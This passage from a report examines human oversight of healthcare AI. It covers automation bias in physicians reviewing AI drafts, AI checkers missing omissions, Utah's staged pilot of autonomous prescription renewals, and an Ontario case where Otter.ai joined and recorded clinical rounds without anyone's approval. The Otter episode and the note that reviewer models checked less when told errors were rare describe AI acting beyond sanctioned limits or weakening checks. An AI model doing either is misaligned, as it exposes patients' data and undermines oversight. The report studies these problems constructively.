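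The interviews took place between November 2025 and February 2026, and most participants described what they expected from agents they had never used. The researchers first gave them a short explanation of agentic AI, which may have shaped their answers. The study is therefore better evidence of what staff want settled before a launch than of how agents affect workload. Participants asked for clear limits on what software may do alone, a way to disagree with it, and a say in designing the new workflow. Nurses' unions could put these points into contracts, along with paid time for checking the software's work and protection from discipline for overriding it in good faith.

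### Training supervisors

A nurse told Mache and colleagues, "Without training and involvement, this will either be rejected or blindly trusted." The Pakistani trial suggests that even 20 hours of general lessons about AI are not enough. Training for supervisors should be more specific to the job.

Training should start with the mistakes this particular tool makes. Physicians should know that a fluent, sympathetic draft reply can answer a patient's question and miss the emergency behind it. They should see examples from their own specialty, which the hospital should update when the vendor changes the model. Biro and Ratwani say that MedStar's training materials can warn physicians about the errors their study found.

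Staff also need practice. A hospital could build a test inbox with 20 or 30 drafts, plant errors in some, and then show each physician what they missed. This would probably make a bigger impression than a slide about automation bias, particularly on physicians who thought the drafts were safe. Medical schools have begun to try related exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year students a lecture on AI's limitations and then a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. There is still little direct evidence that such practice helps clinicians miss fewer errors months later, so hospitals should retest staff.

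Finally, supervisors have to know when and how to intervene. A clinic could require physicians to write their own reply or phone the patient whenever a message mentions chest pain, a swollen leg or a new symptom in a small child. Staff should also know who can switch off the drafts, because if three physicians correct the same outdated vaccine advice in one morning, the error remains in their colleagues' drafts.

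### Do clinicians lose the skill?

Supervision works only if the supervisor can still do the job. Physicians who rarely write replies from scratch may gradually get worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. The best evidence on this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a Polish study which found that doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. The finding caused concern, but the study only compared rates before and after the introduction, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

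*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

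| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. The study can't rule out a modest loss, since the confidence intervals include odds of detection 21% lower in the inexperienced group and 24% lower in the experienced group. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

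Korom and colleagues saw signs of learning at Penda, perhaps because clinicians there wrote their own notes and plans before the software commented. A physician who receives a finished draft gets less practice. This is speculation, and results from colonoscopy may not apply to writing messages. A clinic could get some direct evidence by withholding drafts for a random 10% of messages. Physicians would keep in practice, and the clinic could compare the errors in those replies with the errors in replies that began as drafts.

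### Can review be improved?

Biro and colleagues tested physicians on an ordinary editing screen, so a supporter of case-by-case authorisation could reasonably blame the screen for the errors physicians missed. Better tools might show where each statement came from, slow people down when the stakes are high and measure how well they check. The evidence for these features is uneven.

**Showing sources or reasoning.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that users defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, which is a good reason to make checking easier. But it also finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

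In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a plain answer (30.6%). They did so far more often with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, following its wrong first choice 80% of the time.

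*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* adds a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. Showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, though the estimates were very imprecise.

A model's reasoning can also make a wrong diagnosis sound convincing, while a link to a source, such as the patient's last blood test, gives the physician independent evidence to check. Stanford plans to add such links to ChatEHR. They are probably worth building, but they would do little for the ketoacidosis reply, where the problem was a possibility the draft left out.

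**Warnings about doubtful drafts.** Warnings can draw physicians' attention to the cases that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

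This is the most encouraging result for improving review. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. In practice, the benefit would depend heavily on the traffic light's accuracy, since a green light on a faulty draft could make physicians even less careful.

Evidence that slowing physicians down reduces errors is weak. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, which prompts people to reconsider their first thought, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Hiding the draft until the physician has formed an opinion might prevent some errors, but it could also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but had little effect when they saw them late.

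Extra review time probably helps only if people use it to look something up. In an experiment on AI reviewers checking financial drafts, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These were AI models, so the percentages can't be applied to physicians. A hospital that wants to slow down risky approvals should require a specific check, such as opening the allergy list before approving an antibiotic, rather than add a ten-second delay to the send button, which will mostly annoy people.

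**Measuring reviewers.** Hospitals need a detection rate to use the formula, and planting errors is the most direct way to get one. The test drafts must go to a simulated inbox or be blocked from reaching patients. Four errors are too few to estimate one physician's detection rate reliably. Even with 50 errors, a measured rate of one-third would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it makes sense to pool results across a clinic. Checking a sample of completed actions, as Utah does with prescription renewals, can also help show what reviewers missed in real work.

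Measurement alone may not improve checking. Penda's clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved after they started receiving personal scores, but they also got coaching and faster software in the same period. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because mistakes would seem more common. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers told that 3% of drafts were faulty, when the real figure was 30%, made about seven fewer lookups per draft. It is not known whether clinicians respond the same way, but a hospital could test this cheaply.

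A second AI system could also check every draft before the physician sees it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using consultation notes with one planted error each. The AI checkers were fairly good at telling a sound note from one with added or altered content, but they performed close to chance when the error was an omission. Physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so this weakness seems specific to the AI checkers.

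Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. Fox works for a company with a commercial interest in AI evaluation, and the method is untested on messages. If it worked equally well there, it would catch about 12 of the 33 faulty replies that physicians let through in the example above, but it would also raise about 59 false alarms per 1,000 drafts.

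That estimate assumes that the software and the physicians miss different errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader's value depends on this, and proposes that health systems check whether it holds. A hospital with a set of planted errors could run the software on the ones its physicians missed.

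## Utah's prescription renewals and the staged reduction of physician review

Having a physician approve every AI draft takes time and still lets many errors through. Utah is testing whether an agent can handle one routine task, renewing prescriptions for long-term medicines, without that approval. The agent comes from Doctronic, which runs a free AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors for $39.

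Utah plans a staged release, in which the agent is allowed to do more at each step only if results from the previous step support it. At first, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, which is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. Later, the agent would send renewals by itself, which would be A3, and physicians would check all of them afterwards and eventually only a sample.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

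The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a government relaxes particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to learn whether the rules should change. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. The agency that regulates the field must also sign any agreement to relax a rule, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Applicants give the office a working version of the product to test and attack before the agreement is signed (*Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy).

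Utah announced the Doctronic pilot on 6 January 2026. The signatures on the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), date from 23 and 24 October 2025. In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to:

- act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals
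- enforce certain telehealth rules, provided the agent follows the agreed procedure
- discipline physicians for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the agent, if they had no direct contact with the patient

The promise to protect physicians' licences will matter most if they stop reviewing each renewal, because their names will then appear on prescriptions they have never seen. The promise does not protect them financially, because patients can still sue. The office requires companies to carry insurance against malpractice claims involving AI or cover the cost themselves. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable.

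Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She has no refills left and can't see her doctor for six weeks. Under the agreement, her renewal would go through these steps:

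1. Disclosure. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain.
2. Identity. She creates a free account, and an outside service verifies who she is.
3. Prescription. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it turns her away and gives her an email address for technical support.
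4. Dispensing records. The software queries Surescripts, a network that supplies records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
5. Medical questions. The agent confirms what she takes and why. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had.
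6. Decision. The agent applies clinical guidelines and, if it finds the renewal appropriate, approves it for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first stage, a physician then reviews it. The pharmacy she chose receives it with a label showing that it came from an AI system.

The agent must escalate a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is too complex, has conflicting information or suggests a complication from the medicine. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal back to a Doctronic physician. The agreement doesn't include the thresholds for complexity, so outsiders can't judge how cautious they are.

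Medical Economics (2026) reported that in January 2026 Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the agent did not clear.

The agent can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs, but Utah has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital. Many of the remaining 190 are familiar, such as atorvastatin for cholesterol and cetirizine for allergies. The list doesn't include methotrexate, but it does include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a mistake with either could cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

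### The stages, and what Utah counts

The table below shows the stages in the signed agreement.

| Stage | What physicians check | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | First 250 patients |
| Phase two | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| Phase three | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Indefinitely |

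Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first 250 as patients, while Medical Economics describes them as renewal decisions in each drug class. The signed agreement counts patients and sets no separate number for each class.

Utah has since changed the rule. According to the office's FAQ, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and still needs the office's approval. The FAQ describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't quite match the contract, since one patient may renew several prescriptions.

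The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the agent, among other things, but doesn't set a minimum agreement rate. Utah's newer pilots for first prescriptions require at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that should always block a prescription. Without a minimum, the office has to decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough. By then, the company will have spent months on the pilot and will be pressing to move to the next stage.

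### What the first five months showed

In May, Utah published data on the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest to a physician. Some reports put physicians' agreement with its recommendations at 91% and others at 97%. Both figures come from the state's data sheet but measure different things, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains.

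The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, that physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of all cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate based on the information the agent had gathered.

The table below converts the percentages into a typical 1,000 requests.

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
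|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Renew | Neither found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed that more information was needed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician thought the agent was too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is too favourable because second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so their verdicts could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. They might also have doubted some of the renewals that the first physician approved. Using 97% rather than 91% could decide whether an agent advances, since the standard for newer pilots is 95%.

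Utah's AI office reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible, but it requires two physicians to judge the same random sample of cases independently. Ideally, neither would know the agent's recommendation, to guard against automation bias.

Doctronic's own physicians did all the reviews in the five-month data, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review, which is essential before anyone relies on these figures.

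Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement as none, minor or minor to moderate. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that attacked the software found possible weaknesses, but the office thinks typical users are unlikely to be harmed.

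The office acknowledges on the same page that it has no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Easier renewals might therefore help, but the pilot has not shown that patients take their medicines more reliably.

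The agent may become less cautious, since Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. According to the data sheet, as quoted by Human Progress, overcaution is welcome in a new system and Utah isn't rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic does make the agent less cautious, physicians should start their reviews over, because the earlier ones tested a more cautious version. The agreement does not require the count of reviews to restart.

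Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to the FAQ, the office decides separately whether to extend the agreement. The FAQ does not report an extension or a move to phase two.

### How much 250 clean cases can prove

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. An error that happens once in 500 renewals will often not appear in the first 250.

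If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, which is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no errors. For small rates, this limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
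|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Finding no serious errors in phase one would therefore still be compatible with as many as 120 in the next 10,000 renewals. The real number could be far lower, but phase one would be too small to show it. If another 1,000 cases in phase two were also free of serious errors, the limit would fall to 24, but by then the agent would already have sent 1,000 renewals without prior review.

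The same calculation supports Utah's decision to count each medication group separately, which was the right one. The drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across them, each class would have about 28, and 28 cases without an error can only rule out error rates above about 10%. If the new groups match those classes, physicians must review 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance, and if they find no errors, the upper limit on each group's error rate is 1.2%.

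Results for the common drugs in a group may hide problems with the rarely prescribed ones. The cardiovascular group could reach 250 cases almost entirely on amlodipine and lisinopril, with hardly any patients on sacubitril-valsartan, a drug for heart failure. Utah could require a minimum number of cases for each higher-risk drug.

The rule of three is also valid only if reviewers catch every serious error. If they missed two-thirds, as physicians did with faulty message drafts, a clean record in 250 cases would be compatible with a true serious-error rate as high as 3.6%. The rule also requires independent cases, but Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back for a second or third prescription. If the agent mishandles one patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the mistake in all three renewals, and three correct renewals for one healthy patient add little more evidence than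 one.

### How long sampling takes to find an error

In phase three, physicians would check between 5% and 10% of renewals. Suppose the agent makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals and physicians check a random 10%. On average, the agent would have processed about 10,000 renewals and made about ten serious errors by the time physicians checked one of those errors.

This is only an average, and after 10,000 renewals there would still be a 37% chance that the sample contained no errors. For a 95% chance of sampling at least one, Doctronic would have to process about 30,000 renewals, with around 30 errors among them. At a sampling rate of 5%, these renewal counts double.

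Random sampling works well for estimating how often common problems occur, and it would quickly reveal an agent that had started to get one renewal in 20 wrong. But it is much too slow to protect patients from rare, serious errors. Reviewers should look for those by concentrating on the drugs where mistakes do the most harm.

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners and physicians have time for 1,000 reviews. A flat 10% sample would include about 50 of the blood thinner renewals. Physicians could instead check all 500 and still sample about 5% of the rest. They would find fewer mistakes with allergy tablets, but that seems a good trade.

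Pharmacists, complaints and reports of harm may also reveal errors outside the sample. But Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes that it "becomes aware" of, and a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company. Utah could phone a random sample of patients a few weeks after their renewals, as researchers did in the trial at Penda.

### The medical board's objection

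On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The board also disputed the idea that renewals are administrative work. It argued that each renewal is an occasion to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) took a similar view in its own letter, adding that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

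The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was in phase one, so a licensed physician still approved every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also said that the board's role is advisory and that letters like the board's should result from public meetings.

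The state's answer is fairly convincing for phase one. If physicians do assess every renewal, suspension would mainly have taken a convenient service away from patients. But the pilot is meant to move beyond phase one, and the safety of reviewed renewals is little evidence that it is safe to stop reviewing them. As ACP pointed out, the agreement rates do not by themselves show that the agent is safe to use independently. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

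The board has the better case on consultation. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, discussed the pilot with the board at a March meeting, which seven of the letter's 11 signatories missed, according to the minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). But that meeting took place more than two months after the launch. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share the pilot's results with the board, so everyone involved knew that the board had an interest in the pilot.

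The board also removed the procedural objection by unanimously ratifying the letter at a public meeting on 21 May. Two of the members who voted for it had not signed it, according to the minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The board voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office, which has since set up a working group with the board and asked it to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The office should have asked for that help with the first proposal, since objections are easier to deal with before a contract exists.

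Neither side has shown how the agent compares with ordinary care. The board described a careful reassessment at every renewal, but many busy practices approve requests from a queue after only a brief look. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agent does better or worse than those practices. Utah could ask independent physicians to judge a mix of renewals from the agent and local clinics, without telling them which were which. If the agent made serious errors no more often than the clinics did, the board's strongest argument would be much weaker.

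### Should the agent have to see the patient's record?

Alan Smith, who chairs the board, warned at the May meeting that the agent's judgement can only be as good as its information, and that patients may leave things out. The woman taking lisinopril may not know that her last blood test showed declining kidney function. Surescripts would show that a pharmacy dispensed the drug but would not show the test result. Physicians who review only what the agent collected would also miss the problem.

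Access to her EHR could fill that gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) acknowledges that the record may contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies and notes showing that a doctor has stopped a drug. But the office recommended against requiring access for renewals.

The office mainly argues that Utah doesn't demand this of others who renew prescriptions. Emergency doctors often work without a full record, and telehealth companies renew medicines for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The office also worried about access for people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate it cites.

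The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The agent can do neither, and a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment.

The office considered three options:

| Option | What would happen |
|---|---|
| A | Doctronic obtains the patient's record, or the patient has a free telehealth visit, before the agent can renew |
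| B | Doctronic recommends sharing the record or having a free visit, and asks patients who decline for their reason |
| C | No change |

It chose B, partly because patients' reasons for declining would show what stops them from sharing their records. But option A would not exclude people who have no doctor or no accessible record. They would need one free telehealth visit on their first or second use of the service. Some would decline and lose access, but that is a much smaller burden than one would infer from the 22% figure.

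The office also argued that the record would add little because the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The rest of its memorandum undermines this claim. There, the office identifies kidney function as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and the list includes both metformin and statins. The office also proposes requiring current laboratory results to renew certain blood thinners, and a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

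Those proposals are better than the office's general argument. For a cetirizine renewal, the patient's answers and dispensing history are probably enough. The agent should not renew apixaban without a recent kidney test from the EHR, a laboratory or a new visit. Utah could set the information requirement drug by drug, which would protect the patients at greatest risk without making everyone else share their records.

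Another problem noted in the memorandum was that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, and its later presentation to the board lists updated terms among the pilot's changes. Preserving patients' legal rights in a contract is of little use if the company asks patients to waive them when they create an account.

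### From renewals to first prescriptions

Mello, who is listed as a member of Utah's health care AI advisory group, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk. But she warned of scope creep, in which approval of one use of AI soon leads to much wider use. By then, Utah had approved another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines.

Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One covers renewals, while the others extend to first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's published results offer little support for this extension because they cover only renewals of drugs a clinician had already chosen, and a physician checked each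 renewal.

Utah has at least made the rules for these pilots stricter. Nolla Health's acne agent can prescribe only certain creams and gels, only to adults, and must not treat severe cases or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. If there is a serious adverse event or critical failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, and the agent automatically returns to full physician review.

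Doctronic's October 2025 agreement has no such automatic return. The office can cancel the pilot, but officials may hesitate to take such a drastic step over one ambiguous case. If Utah extends the agreement, it should add the automatic return and a 95% pass mark based on the first physician's verdict before the agent sends any renewals by itself.

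## Tools outside the safety process in Ontario and the US Veterans Health Administration

Utah's officials knew which agent was renewing prescriptions, what it could do and who reviewed its work. Hospitals often know less about the AI their staff use. At a hospital in Ontario, an unapproved transcription tool recorded physicians discussing their patients. The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) approved two AI chat tools for use with patient information but had no formal way to find out whether the tools were putting patients at risk.

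### How Otter.ai got into the meeting

Otter.ai is a meeting assistant. Once a user gives it access to a calendar, it can join scheduled video calls, transcribe them and send a summary to the other participants. The legal scholar Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that it does this without direct action by the user.

On 23 September 2024, Otter joined the hospital's virtual hepatology rounds, where physicians discuss patients with liver disease. It used the account of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier. The hospital reported the breach to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, which gave its conclusions in a letter to the hospital dated 27 October 2025, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The table below lists the events in order.

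| What happened | Control that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The physician used a personal email address in the meeting group | Calendar membership: this broke hospital policy, but nothing prevented it | The hospital's revised policy tells staff to use only their hospital credentials |
| The physician left in June 2023, but the invitation stayed in his personal calendar | Leavers' accounts: the organiser did not remove him from the invitation | The commissioner recommended an audit of how the hospital ends leavers' access, including calendar invitations |
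| In September 2024, he installed Otter on his own device | Policy on outside tools: the hospital had not approved Otter, and his privacy training had not covered AI | The hospital updated its policy and training and blocked such tools on its network |
| Otter joined the rounds and recorded them | Admission to meetings: nobody had to let it in | The commissioner recommended a virtual lobby, where the host approves each participant |
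| Otter emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the people on the invitation | Containment: the hospital relied on the physician to ask Otter to delete the data | The commissioner told the hospital to ask Otter itself |

The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients who were in the hospital at the time. The hospital learned of the recording only because of Otter's email. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. Bettelheim writes that some recipients no longer worked there when the email went out, but it is unclear from the commissioner's letter whether those 12 left before or after that.

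No one at the hospital approved the recording or the email beforehand. Otter was in effect taking delegated action (A3 on Liu and Liu's scale), but the hospital had never set limits for it.

Enforcing the rule against personal email addresses through the calendar system would have stopped the chain of events earliest. If the system had accepted only hospital addresses, the physician would have lost the invitation when the hospital closed his email account. Instead, the rule depended on every physician and meeting organiser following it. The commissioner's eight recommendations don't include technical enforcement, which seems an oversight, since many calendar systems can restrict invitations in this way.

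The hospital's changes would probably not have prevented the incident. Its firewall blocks Otter on site, but the former physician had installed the tool on a personal device and no longer worked there. New training and policies would not have reached him either. The commissioner's recommendations on departing staff and meeting lobbies address the problem much more directly. A lobby also works regardless of how a tool obtained the meeting link, though a host who admits 40 people with one click may let in a meeting assistant too.

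The response was also slow. The hospital notified patients or their representatives on 17 December 2024, 12 weeks after the meeting. It asked the physician to request that Otter delete the recording, but he never replied. More than a year after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter had deleted it. The commissioner asked for a progress update by 27 January 2026.

### Approved chat tools at the VHA

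The VHA's two authorised tools are Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and VA GPT, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) built. Staff give either tool clinical information and a prompt, and can copy the answer into a patient's record. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum published on 15 January, warned of a potential risk to patients. The inspectors found no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

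The inspectors traced part of the problem to a lack of coordination. An informal collaboration between the National AI Institute, which had three staff, and the department's Chief AI Officer drove the VHA's work on AI. Neither office coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the chat tools for clinical use. The safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors that several attempts to make contact had led to one meeting but no joint working group.

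The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The inspectors searched the VHA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

This does not show that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without realising that a chat tool had contributed. The VHA also had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI. The inspectors cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical notes, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. With so many staff using the tools, some errors of this kind very likely occurred, although neither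 document identifies a patient who was harmed.

Federal agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on health. The VA put its ambient scribe in this category, which required testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. It left out its chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines. But when the inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes, much the same job as the scribe's. The VA should have classified the products by how staff used them rather than by what they were sold as.

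VA leaders had a reason for their approach, because federal guidance also told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The VA could not test everything that staff might type into a general-purpose tool, but it could test the prompts that many clinicians share. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through their own evidence, with prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and then checked the output against the sources. The VA did not require any such review of clinicians' prompts.

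Duke University Health System in North Carolina requires more checks the more widely staff share a prompt for Scout, its tool for searching and summarising patients' records. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), anyone can save a prompt for personal use and check each answer. To share it with up to about five people, a team must show a success rate above 85% on at least five patients' cases. Sharing with up to about 20 people requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and wider use requires formal approval and continuing automated checks.

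These thresholds are low. Five successes in a row are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%, by the calculation used for Utah's renewals. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds, and only two of the 752 saved prompts in use had completed formal approval. But the amount of checking rightly rises with the number of patients a bad prompt could affect.

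### How the VA responded

The January memorandum had some effect before the final report appeared. The VA gave the National Center for Patient Safety a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee. The centre also planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise when AI had contributed to an incident. The centre had asked for this category in 2025, but the VA shares the system with the Defense Health Agency, which had made no formal decision.

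In June, the inspectors recommended that the VHA define the permitted clinical uses of chat tools, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to those tools, and bring AI risks into its existing safety programmes. The VHA agreed, though only "in principle" to the first recommendation, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. That is 15 months after the first warning, and staff can keep using the tools in the meantime. The tools are also changing. Neither had web search when the inspectors examined them, but the VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat now has it.

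In one respect, the VHA's approved tools were harder to oversee than Ontario's unapproved one. Otter emailed everyone, so the hospital could work out which meeting it had recorded and which patients were affected. When a clinician pastes an error from VA GPT into a chart, it looks like any other sentence there, so the VHA has little ability to trace it back to the tool.

### Why staff use unapproved tools

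Staff mostly use unapproved tools to save time. In Wolters Kluwer's US survey, 45% of the care providers who had used one said their main reason was a faster workflow, and another 24% said it worked better than the approved tools. More than half of administrators also cited speed, according to Healthcare Dive. PharmiWeb's *Wolters Kluwer survey highlights threat of shadow AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that in a British version of the survey, about a third of users said they had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked a function they wanted. Wolters Kluwer is a vendor, but independent research suggests the same.

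In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed written answers from 357 physicians who already used AI at work. Some had asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on a rare condition or a puzzling set of symptoms. One had entered information from complex radiology reports to produce letters that patients could understand. Others used AI out of curiosity, and a few had programmed their own tools. The answers date from the winter of 2023–24, when hospitals had fewer approved products to offer, so some of these needs may since have been met.

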